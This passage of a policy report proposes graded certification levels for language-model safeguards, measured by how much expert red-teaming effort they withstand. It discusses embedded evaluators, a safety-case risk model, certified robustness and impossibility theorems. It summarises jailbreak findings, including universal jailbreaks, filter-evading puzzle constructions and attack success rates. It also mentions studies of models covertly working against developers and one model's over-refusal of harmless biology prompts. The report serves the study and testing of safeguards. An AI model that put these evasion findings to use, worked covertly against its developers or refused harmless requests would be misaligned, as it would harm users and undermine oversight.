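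The sec-certs project, led by researchers at Masaryk University, has since tried to measure them. In *sec-certs* (2024), Janovsky and colleagues used software to read the documents behind thousands of Common Criteria certificates and match the products to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Meeting some of the requirements was associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but it may not show that the requirements made the products safer, because vendors that can meet demanding requirements may simply be better at writing software.

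The project mainly compared certified products with each other. Comparing them with uncertified ones is harder, because researchers look for flaws where they expect to find something important. Suppose a certified product has 10 flaws and outsiders find 80% of them, while an obscure uncertified rival has 20 flaws and outsiders find 20%. The public record will show eight flaws in the certified product and four in the rival, so the certified product will look worse even though it has half as many flaws.

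A fair comparison would need similar products that differ only in certification. Few exist, because governments often require certification for the products they care about most. If a scheme for language models had more applicants than it could test, it could choose the first group by lottery and use the rest as a comparison group. Independent testers could then attack all the applicants' models a year later. The result would be imprecise because there are only a handful of leading developers, but including smaller companies that build products on the same models would help.

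One study of a different kind of certificate did have a comparison group. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than well-known sites do, and TRUSTe's checks were too lax to keep the dubious ones out. Seals from a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, appeared to have some positive value. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

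Website seals cost far less than a Common Criteria evaluation, so the result doesn't carry over directly. It would be most relevant to a cheap bottom grade for language models, because the developers most eager to buy one might be those with no other evidence that their models resist attack.

### Repairs to Common Criteria

When the US scheme switched from EALs to approved Protection Profiles, vendors lost much of their freedom to write an easy Security Target, and two laboratories testing similar firewalls now do much the same work. Evaluations also became faster, with a goal of about six months.

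The US reform addressed vendors' control over what gets evaluated, but it made evaluations less thorough. Most of the scheme's profiles require little more than a search for publicly known weaknesses and some basic attacks, and evaluators no longer routinely study source code as they did at EAL4. Vendors also know the tests in more detail than before, which makes it easier to prepare for them. A product for which no profile exists can't get a US certificate at all, which is a particular problem for new technology.

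In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates changed their agreement. They had accepted certificates up to EAL4 from any member's scheme, but now accept them only up to EAL2 unless the evaluation follows a Protection Profile that several countries developed together. Vendors therefore had less to gain from taking a product to whichever country had the most lenient laboratories, but a vendor with a deeper evaluation might also get no credit abroad for the extra work. European countries kept a separate agreement for higher levels, particularly for smart cards, where they had laboratories whose judgement they trusted.

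A similar choice will arise for language models. Countries can fairly easily accept each other's results from automated tests with fixed rules, because another laboratory can repeat the tests. It is harder to accept the judgement of an expert team one doesn't know.

Supervision is meant to correct laboratories' incentives without changing who pays them. Accreditation bodies check a laboratory's staff and methods, and the certification scheme reviews its reports. This probably catches careless or incomplete work, but a reviewer who only reads the report is unlikely to notice an attack that the laboratory never thought of. Supervision also requires scarce experts. The GAO found in 2006 that the US scheme was losing its evaluation reviewers, and slow reviews have delayed FIPS 140 certificates for years.

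Repeating some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would be easier for a hosted language model than for most hardware, since the supervisor needs only an account. Suppose that a scheme retests one certified model in ten, chosen at random, and that a lenient laboratory wrongly passes three models a year. The chance of retesting at least one wrongly passed model is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, in one year and 79% over five years. This might worry a laboratory that would lose its licence, if the second team could find what the first had missed.

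Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with government approving its standards. They also propose standard contract terms, so companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. No such body exists yet, and developers have been negotiating terms with each tester separately.

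### Testers inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. The resulting arrangements differ considerably.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it also decides which information belongs in them.

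A separate agreement with the consulting firm Accenture covers safeguard testing, among other work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

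OpenAI chose four outside groups in November. Apollo Research is examining whether models work covertly against their developers, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

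The table compares three of these arrangements with testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Tester | Who pays | Who publishes | What the developer can hold back | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR | Information in preset categories, as judged by Anthropic | Anthropic chooses its evaluators |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic approves reports from its newer evaluators | Potentially anything, through that approval | Anthropic chooses its evaluators |
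| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Transluce | Results on internal-only models; OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The institute, often with the developer's agreement | Depends on the agreement | The developer can decline |

The entry on Anthropic's approval of reports comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

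#### Payment and dependence

Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester can depend on a developer in other ways. Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for each extension of its access, and hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027. A harsh report might put that at risk. Transluce has some protection, since it will publish which requests OpenAI declined and can take complaints to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

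*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's people are socially too close to those they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be true, but so few people can assess advanced models that excluding everyone with friends in the industry would leave hardly any testers. The ties are a reason to have a second team repeat METR's work where possible.

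A central fund could pay testers and assign them to developers, much as in Gujarat, but this would conflict with a proposal the companies have discussed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the proposal would protect trade secrets by stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations as well as individuals, each tester would have only one client and would find it much harder to offend that client.

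#### Publication and redaction

METR's first report under the new arrangement shows the limits of the right to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

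METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that the gap exists and roughly where it is. They still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, much like the shopkeepers who could not see the evaluation of their card terminals. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

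Reports on safeguard testing should need fewer redactions, because a competitor gains little from learning how many testers took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. A standard could bar developers from redacting these facts.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research come close to this in one respect. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but makes it harder to report problems that employees know about and that are not in the records.

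#### Access

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

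OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Access to a company's internal messages and employees matters less for a robustness claim than the dispute suggests. A team can attack a chatbot's safeguards without reading the company's Slack, although messages about known weaknesses would save it time. Access to employees matters more for finding out whether the company tested its safeguards five times and reported only the best result.

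The larger gap is that most of the embedded teams' work at OpenAI concerns how models behave during training and inside the company. However independent the assessors were, a buyer would learn little from it about how long a skilled outsider would need to get past the safeguards. Accenture's work for Anthropic includes safeguards, but Anthropic pays for it and has the most control over the report.

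#### Government testers and refusals

A government tester does not need a developer's fees, and it can examine competing models without belonging to any of the companies. It may still need a developer's cooperation, and its independence does not help users if the developer can withhold the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute.

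Government bodies can also withhold their results. CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, for example, became public only through Anthropic. A developer would have had no reason to mention a bad verdict, and officials may also have political reasons not to publish one.

A grading scheme could treat a developer's refusal of a tester more strictly than current arrangements do. The developer could object to a tester for a stated conflict of interest, but the scheme would choose the replacement. If the developer turned down every tester, the public register would show the refusal next to the model's name, and the model would have no grade.

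## What each level could require, and how high the levels can go

A certification scheme could define a few levels, each with a stated attacker, a threshold, a depth of testing and an expiry date. The four levels below are this report's illustration, and no standards body or company has proposed them. Some of the numbers come from published tests, and the rest are placeholders for values that a real scheme would have to determine through trials.

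### Four draft levels

Each certificate covers one kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, and one configuration of one product. A model's name is not enough to identify the configuration. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna but kept the July versions, under the same names, in Codex and ChatGPT Work. The configuration also includes how long the model reasons before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, according to Timm and colleagues.

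| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who runs publicly known techniques without adapting them | One expert with 40 hours | Five experts with four weeks | Ten experts with 12 weeks and 700,000 hours of processor time |
| Test | 1,500 static combinations of known techniques | 20 experts working separately and adapting their attacks | Five adaptive teams working separately | Two adaptive teams working separately |
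| Threshold | No combination works on more than 75% of harmful requests | No expert completes more than two of ten harmful tasks | No team completes more than two of ten, and the developer publishes a safety case | As Level 3, and a government body accepts the safety case |
| Testers' access | Ordinary account | Ordinary accounts | Also a description of the safeguards, and versions with some of them switched off | Also the model's internals and the classifiers' scores |
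| Validity | Three months, with a new test after each change | Six months, with weekly automated tests | As Level 2, with a permanent bug bounty | As Level 2, with experts attacking continuously |
| Tester | Anyone, including the developer, using the scheme's secret requests; the scheme repeats one test in ten | Outside experts whom the scheme chooses and pays | As Level 2, with at least one team new to the product | As Level 3, with government testers checking the raw records |

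From Level 2 upwards, new weights or tools require new expert testing. The ten tasks are ones the model can do without its safeguards but other available models cannot. The scheme fixes the list when testing starts, so a rival's later release cannot make the test easier to pass. An attack that succeeds with a safeguard switched off counts only once testers have repeated it on the complete product.

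The certificate also reports how many harmless requests in the same field the product answers, for the same reason that Artificial Analysis includes such requests in its Safety Index. The draft sets no minimum because a fixed one could exclude a well-protected product. SecureBio found, for example, that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless biology prompts.

A developer that earns a level may publish one sentence or short statement, followed by its expiry date:

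- Level 1: "On [date], none of 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques reliably obtained help with [harm] from [version]; the test did not include attackers who adapt."
- Level 2: "By [date], 20 outside experts had each spent 40 hours attacking [version] through ordinary accounts, and none had completed more than two of ten tasks involving [harm]."
- Level 3: "By [date], five outside teams of five experts had each spent four weeks attacking [version] with a description of its safeguards, and none had completed more than two of ten tasks involving [harm]. We will repair or restrict the product within [period] if our estimate of the risk approaches [limit]."
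- Level 4: "By [date], two outside teams of ten experts had each spent 12 weeks attacking [version] with access to its internals, and none had completed more than two of ten tasks involving [harm]. [Government body] accepts our estimate that the product adds less than [limit] to the yearly risk."

The statements describe tests that took place and never call a product "robust" or "secure". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't specify an attacker or an amount of effort. These rules would not have allowed OpenAI to publish that claim. Readers had more reason than usual to want both details, because Astra was the first model OpenAI released at its Critical level of cyber capability.

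### Where the numbers come from

Level 1 uses the size and threshold of FAR.AI's test. If none of 1,500 random combinations works, probably fewer than one in 500 such combinations would. FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24% of successful answers, so a combination that worked on 75% of requests might score only 57%. People should regrade the answers from any combination that scores above 55%. The three-month limit is a placeholder, but the test takes few enough resources to repeat often.

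For Level 2, if none of the 20 experts succeeds, the upper bound on the share of similar experts who would succeed in 40 hours is about 14%. That is nearly six times as long as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to break one model in 2025, but the 40-hour figure is otherwise arbitrary. The allowance of two tasks in ten, which lets a product pass despite a narrow jailbreak, is also arbitrary.

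The same calculation gives much weaker results for teams. When n teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 45% for the five teams at Level 3 and 78% for the two at Level 4. Lowering the Level 4 bound to 14% would take 20 teams and more than $40 million, assuming $150 per hour of expert work and $2 per processor-hour. The higher levels therefore rely on giving testers advantages that most attackers lack.

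OpenAI has already provided much of the access that Level 3 requires. It gave the UK institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off particular safeguards during testing. Level 4 also lets outsiders inspect the model itself, which a developer worried about theft might allow only on its own premises.

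At the same assumed prices, the attacker at Level 2 spends $6,000, the team at Level 3 spends $120,000, and the team at Level 4 spends about $2.1 million, including $1.4 million on computing. Each step multiplies the budget by roughly 20. Level 4's computing allowance matches the 700,000 processor hours that OpenAI reports using for automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Level 4 corresponds roughly to RAND's third category of attacker, which includes major criminal groups. No level covers a leading state agency, because nobody could stage a realistic test with a hundred people for a year.

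### From testers' hours to successful attackers

A count of testers' hours does not show how much harm a product would cause. A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find might stop a casual attacker but barely delay one prepared to work for a year. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) connect testers' hours to harm in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a limit. Several of the researchers work at AISI, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes their work as one possible approach.

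Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester obtains and how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Bans would interrupt this work, so testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

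The developer then estimates the harm that attackers would do in a year:

Expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success, so multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successful attempts per year. Clymer and colleagues apply this to novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

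Safeguards make attackers slower. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards this takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes an extra E(r) days, which the developer estimates from the testers' results. After the longer period, the attacker has the same chance of success as an unhindered attacker had after the shorter one:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

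The table applies this to 100 attempts a year by people who make one request a day. All the figures are invented.

| Length of attempt | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with no safeguards | Safeguards that cost two days per answer | Safeguards that fall to one jailbreak after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40 | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
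| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 20% | 7% | 17% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In the column for two days per answer, a day's progress takes three days, so an attacker who works for three months gets as far as an unhindered attacker would in one month. The model adds 4.36 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.96 with them, so the safeguards remove 78% of the added risk. Safeguards that fail completely after 60 days remove only 55%, because attackers who work for a year still have ten months to use the jailbreak.

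A level based only on the time to the first universal jailbreak would miss this difference. Testers should also record how long each further answer takes once they have a working method.

The number of attempts is the least certain input, because people planning such attacks keep their plans secret. If there were 1,000 attempts instead of 100, every estimate of expected successes would be ten times higher, but the safeguards would still remove 78% of the added risk. That percentage is therefore better for comparing products. A government deciding whether to allow a product still needs the expected number of successes, however uncertain.

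Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They try to make any errors overstate the risk rather than understate it. For instance, they want testers who are better at jailbreaking than the average novice, earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. Choosing testers this way helps, but it cannot correct a mistaken guess about how many people want to cause harm.

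### Monitoring and response after release

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because far more people can attack the product afterwards. In the safety case, testers therefore keep testing it for as long as it is on sale. They also search the web for new jailbreaks and have money to buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. The developer puts each new result into the same formula and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

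The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues show how to check it. They simulate a year or more of attempts, with all safeguards removed on a chosen day, and measure how quickly successful attacks increase. The increase is gradual because novices need weeks or months to use the model's help. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit. A developer at Level 3 or 4 could run the same simulation and promise to respond within a third of the time the risk takes to cross the limit.

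The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model. In practice, news of a jailbreak would probably attract more people and shorten the three months. The approach also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests. Someone who can launch a cyberattack with an afternoon of the model's help will finish long before the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues do not solve such cases.

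### Three products on the draft scale

A model that passes the static test but has never faced adaptive attackers gets Level 1, with the warning in the published sentence. GPT-5.5 shows why buyers need the warning. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it among their random or expert-guided combinations, but CybersecAsia reports that the UK institute found one within hours of starting its tests. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak before FAR.AI began, so both results can be correct.

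The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing exploits. FAR.AI's chat-only test would not have covered such tasks. OpenAI fixed the reported vulnerabilities before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The released version could still get Level 1, since FAR.AI found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 2 would require testing by 20 new experts.

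The public evidence for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would also have supported Level 1 at most. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing might have met the Level 2 requirement, but the company did not publish how many people took part or how long each one worked.

Fable 5 would have kept its level under the draft despite Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic. The ten tasks would therefore be ones that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report, and the scheme could have confirmed this within a day or two.

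Officials could still reasonably have worried that somebody could extend Amazon's technique. Under the scheme, testers could have given the technique to a few experts for 40 hours each and counted how many of the ten tasks they completed. Officials might also have argued that a model with Mythos 5's abilities needs more than Level 1. Anthropic could have disagreed, but the dispute would then have been about how much protection the public needs rather than whether the safeguards had failed.

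The third case is an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues describe their attackers as low-skilled, but the attackers succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field. Even DeepSeek's hosted service would therefore fail Level 1.

No level in the draft suits downloaded weights. The lower levels assume that attackers can't inspect the model, but anyone who has the weights can. According to CybersecAsia, one attack that uses a model's internals succeeds 96% to 99% of the time on standard benchmarks. The developer also can't keep the promise to repair or restrict the product, since it doesn't control the copies. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to assistants that a developer hosts and exclude open-weight models.

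The certificate for such a model should therefore read "not gradable" instead of giving a number. Its developer could instead claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Testers would check this by retraining the model with a stated budget and seeing whether the ability appears.

### Whether any high level is possible

Some critics would reject Levels 3 and 4. They argue that the number of possible prompts is effectively unlimited, that no proof covers them all, and that well-funded testers have always found an attack that works. On this view, a high grade would only give buyers false confidence.

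The first premise is correct. If a model accepts a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10 to the power of 5 million possible prompts of that length. Even FAR.AI's 67 techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so its 1,500 combinations covered about 0.0015% of them.

But a claim can be provable, and a product hard to break, even when there are too many possibilities to check. Mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many numbers without checking each one. The huge number of possible values for a modern encryption key protects its owner, because an attacker can't try them all. Language models differ because attackers can use their knowledge of language and what they learn from each reply, rather than guessing at random.

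### What certified robustness proves

Certified robustness is an attempt to supply the missing proof. A certificate proves that a model's behaviour can get no worse than a stated limit, as long as the attacker changes the input by no more than a stated amount. Schwinn and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on adversarial alignment, explain that this complements testing, because a successful attack shows only that the behaviour can get at least as bad as what the attack produced. For language models, the gap between the worst behaviour found by testing and the limit that can be proved is very wide, because the models are so large and language is so varied.

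Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) certify a version of Meta's Llama 3 in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defence makes many copies of a prompt, hides random parts of each copy and combines the model's decisions. If an attacker changes only a few words, those words will be hidden in many of the copies.

As a simplified example, suppose a prompt has 100 words, each copy keeps ten of them, and the model refuses every copy of the original. If an attacker changes six words, 52% of the copies contain none of the changes, so the model is still guaranteed to refuse a majority. If the attacker changes seven, only 47% are unaffected and the guarantee no longer holds. Attackers normally rewrite the whole request, which is far more change than the guarantee covers.

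In ordinary tests, the defence also reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. However, the proof does not cover attacks outside the permitted changes. The certificate might be most useful after somebody publishes a jailbreak, because once the model refuses the published version, the proof would also cover copies with a few words changed.

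Longer conversations are harder to certify. If a model has a proven 95% chance of staying safe after each message, the guarantee from multiplying these chances is only 60% over ten messages and 36% over twenty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by grouping similar states of a conversation and treating the moves between groups separately. In one of its examples, this raises the guarantee over twenty messages from about 12% to 24%.

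That is progress, but a 24% guarantee of safety is too low for a commercial product. The proof also covers only small edits to each message, set at five characters in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues tried a more realistic attack that works through meaning, and the six models stayed safe more often than the guarantee required, but they say the certificate does not apply to such attacks. So the second premise also holds for now, since no proof covers the attackers in any of the four levels.

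### What the impossibility theorems assume

A stronger version of the objection is that no such proof can exist. In June 2026 NIST said that a theorem by one of its scientists showed that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

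Vassilev considers a checker that verifies proofs about the prompts a policy blocks. Vassilev's argument uses the statement that every program that outputs a particular blocked prompt is longer than n. For a large enough n, this is true of some prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program shorter than n could search through all the proofs, find that prompt and output it, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements about blocked prompts that the checker cannot verify.

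This argument does not show that a jailbreak exists. The truth that the checker misses is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block the prompt without it. The proof even uses a prompt that the policy already blocks. The general conclusion is also false, because a product that refuses every message has one guardrail and no prompt can get past it. Any valid theorem of this kind must therefore require the product to be useful, and Vassilev's does not. A second version, for models with limited prompt lengths, has the same gap.

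In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) account for usefulness by studying a filter that checks prompts before they reach a model and must let through nearly all innocent ones. They prove that for some models no efficient filter can work, because no program that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a cryptographic puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. The model can do enough computing to solve the puzzle and find the request, but the filter can't.

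The theorem depends on the puzzle being as hard as cryptographers believe, and on a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived but note that attacks on other systems have begun as theoretical curiosities. They prove a similar result for filters that check answers. Neither result covers training the model itself to refuse, or safeguards that read its internal activity, such as the classifiers OpenAI added for GPT-5.6. A filter that uses little compute can miss what a more capable model can interpret, which is a good reason to require deeper testing for products that depend on such a filter.

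*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that one model cannot exactly meet a safety requirement for harmful inputs and a different usefulness requirement for harmless ones. The proof treats inputs as points in a continuous space and the model as a very smooth function. For example, a polynomial that equals x² between 0 and 1 must equal x² everywhere, so it can't equal x³ between 2 and 3. But another polynomial can come within a millionth of each function on its interval. Similarly, the theorem leaves open how close a model can get to meeting both requirements.

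None of these theorems shows how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. They could all be true both of a product that takes ten minutes to break and of one that takes ten experts a year.

### Funded testers since mid-2026

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. By 2025 the UK institute had broken every model it tried, and in 2026 it broke GPT-5.5 and every version of GPT-5.6 it received before launch. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 of the defences they attacked. In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant of the 26 models, although many of those successes would have unlocked only a single behaviour.

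The best evidence that the strongest safeguards can hold for some time against skilled attackers comes from Anthropic. Its bug bounty and outside red teams found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before launch, and the company reported no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1. However, Anthropic reported both results about its own models. OpenAI has published no comparable result for GPT-6 Astra in which outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak.

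Independent tests of the newest models would be more informative, but in September Anthropic declined to give the UK institute its latest model. Nobody has yet published a test in which outside teams with a stated budget as large as Level 3's failed to break a current model. On the public record, no product has earned even Level 2. Level 3 may still be achievable, since developers and testers have rarely run such tests or published the details.

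### A promise about cost

Supporters of graded levels can accept most of the objection. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, but buyers still find it useful to know that one safe resists professional tools for 30 minutes and another for only 15. A level for safeguards would likewise indicate how much effort they can withstand. Vassilev similarly told NIST that defenders should aim to make finding a new exploit require more resources than attackers have.

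This reply answers the theorems, but it depends on a reliable cost estimate. Testers can only measure the cost of the methods they try, and a cheaper one may exist. Evaluators expected the payment terminals to cost $25,000 to break, but a paperclip and some wire were enough. At Level 4, where only two teams take part, the chance of overlooking a cheap method could be considerable. A developer should therefore never report "two teams failed after spending $2.1 million each" as "an attack costs at least $2.1 million".

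The cost can also fall quickly. If a team spends $120,000 on a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost per user is $120, and the next user pays nothing. The promise then holds only if the developer notices and repairs the jailbreak before many people use it. Better AI tools lower costs more slowly but more broadly. If a new tool did nine-tenths of the experts' work, the Level 3 attack would cost $12,000, and every earlier certificate would overstate the protection. The scheme would have to shorten the validity of those certificates or repeat the tests with the new tool.

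No realistic cost would deter some attackers. A state might pay $2 million for help that would otherwise take its own scientists a year. Raising the cost also matters less when a single success would be catastrophic, because one determined group is enough and the developer may have no time to respond. If a model can give help that dangerous in a few answers, even Level 4 would not justify a public release. The developer would have to remove the ability or limit access to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

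## How laws and purchasers could refer to levels

A developer has little reason to pay for an assurance level unless somebody with influence over its business asks for one. A regulator could keep an ungraded model off the market, a government department could refuse to buy it, or an insurer could charge more to cover it. European law already uses assurance levels in some of these ways for chips and software, but no law yet uses them for language model safeguards.

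### Six uses of a level

Suppose the draft scheme above exists. Its Level 2 requires a model to withstand 20 outside experts who each attack it for 40 hours.

A law could make Level 2 a condition of release. A developer that failed would lose all its sales, so it would try hard to pass and would dispute any failure, but it would gain nothing by doing better than a pass. The government would also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release requirement binds only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model needed tests for four kinds of harm, the tests would take 64,000 hours of expert work a year, or about 35 people working full time. With half as many people, either releases would be delayed or the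 tests would be less thorough.

A gentler option is a presumption of compliance, in which the law sets a general duty, such as "appropriate" protection against misuse, and regulators assume that a developer with Level 2 has met it. Developers without Level 2 may prove compliance another way. The certificate is worth roughly what a developer would otherwise spend on lawyers and evidence. Most developers would probably stop at Level 2, because Level 3 would cost more and bring no further legal benefit.

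Purchasers can put a level into a contract without waiting for a law, as US agencies do with FIPS 140. A contract might require the supplier to keep the delivered configuration at Level 2, report any loss of that level within a day, and let the buyer cancel if the supplier doesn't regain it within 30 days. The contract has to mention the configuration because a developer could sell the government a well-protected version and leave the public one as it was. Private buyers have little reason to ask for a level, because if a stranger uses a chatbot to attack a power company, a hospital that bought the same chatbot loses nothing. Governments are more likely to insist on one because they have to deal with the attack.

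A law can require developers to disclose information without setting a minimum level. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws of this general kind in California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A legislature could add a duty to publish the level a model reached. If testing were optional, some developers would avoid it so that they never had to publish a failure, so the law should also require them to list untested models as "ungraded".

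Courts could treat a level as evidence that a developer took reasonable care. If the level gave complete protection from lawsuits, the developer would have no financial reason to fix a weakness that the test missed. The Institute for Security and Technology favours liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", but notes that this principle still needs a workable standard. Liability can also discourage testing, since plaintiffs could later use a report that lists known jailbreaks.

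Insurance rewards gradual improvement better than a pass mark does. In a hypothetical case, an insurer expects $10 million a year in claims from misuse, and tests show that better safeguards would prevent 78% of them. The insurer could then cut the premium by up to $7.8 million, and the developer would gain from any improvement that cost less than it saved in premiums. Real insurers have few past claims to base such estimates on, and the worst cases could cost more than any policy would pay.

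### The European model

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels. The European Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, connects two of them to AVA_VAN, the requirements that set how strong an attacker a product must resist.

| Level in the Act | Risks it should reduce | Minimum evaluation | EUCC requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documents; a scheme may let manufacturers assess themselves | Not offered |
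| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by people with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of the security functions | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus penetration testing | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 |

The Act contains no attack points. Legislators chose the three words, the scheme maps them to AVA_VAN requirements, and technical experts maintain the methods for scoring attacks. The experts can therefore add a new attack to their guidance without asking the European Parliament to amend the Act.

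The level "high" covers both a product that a lone expert might break after a little over two months and one that should resist the same expert for more than six months. The certificate states the AVA_VAN requirement, but a buyer who reads only "high" will miss the difference.

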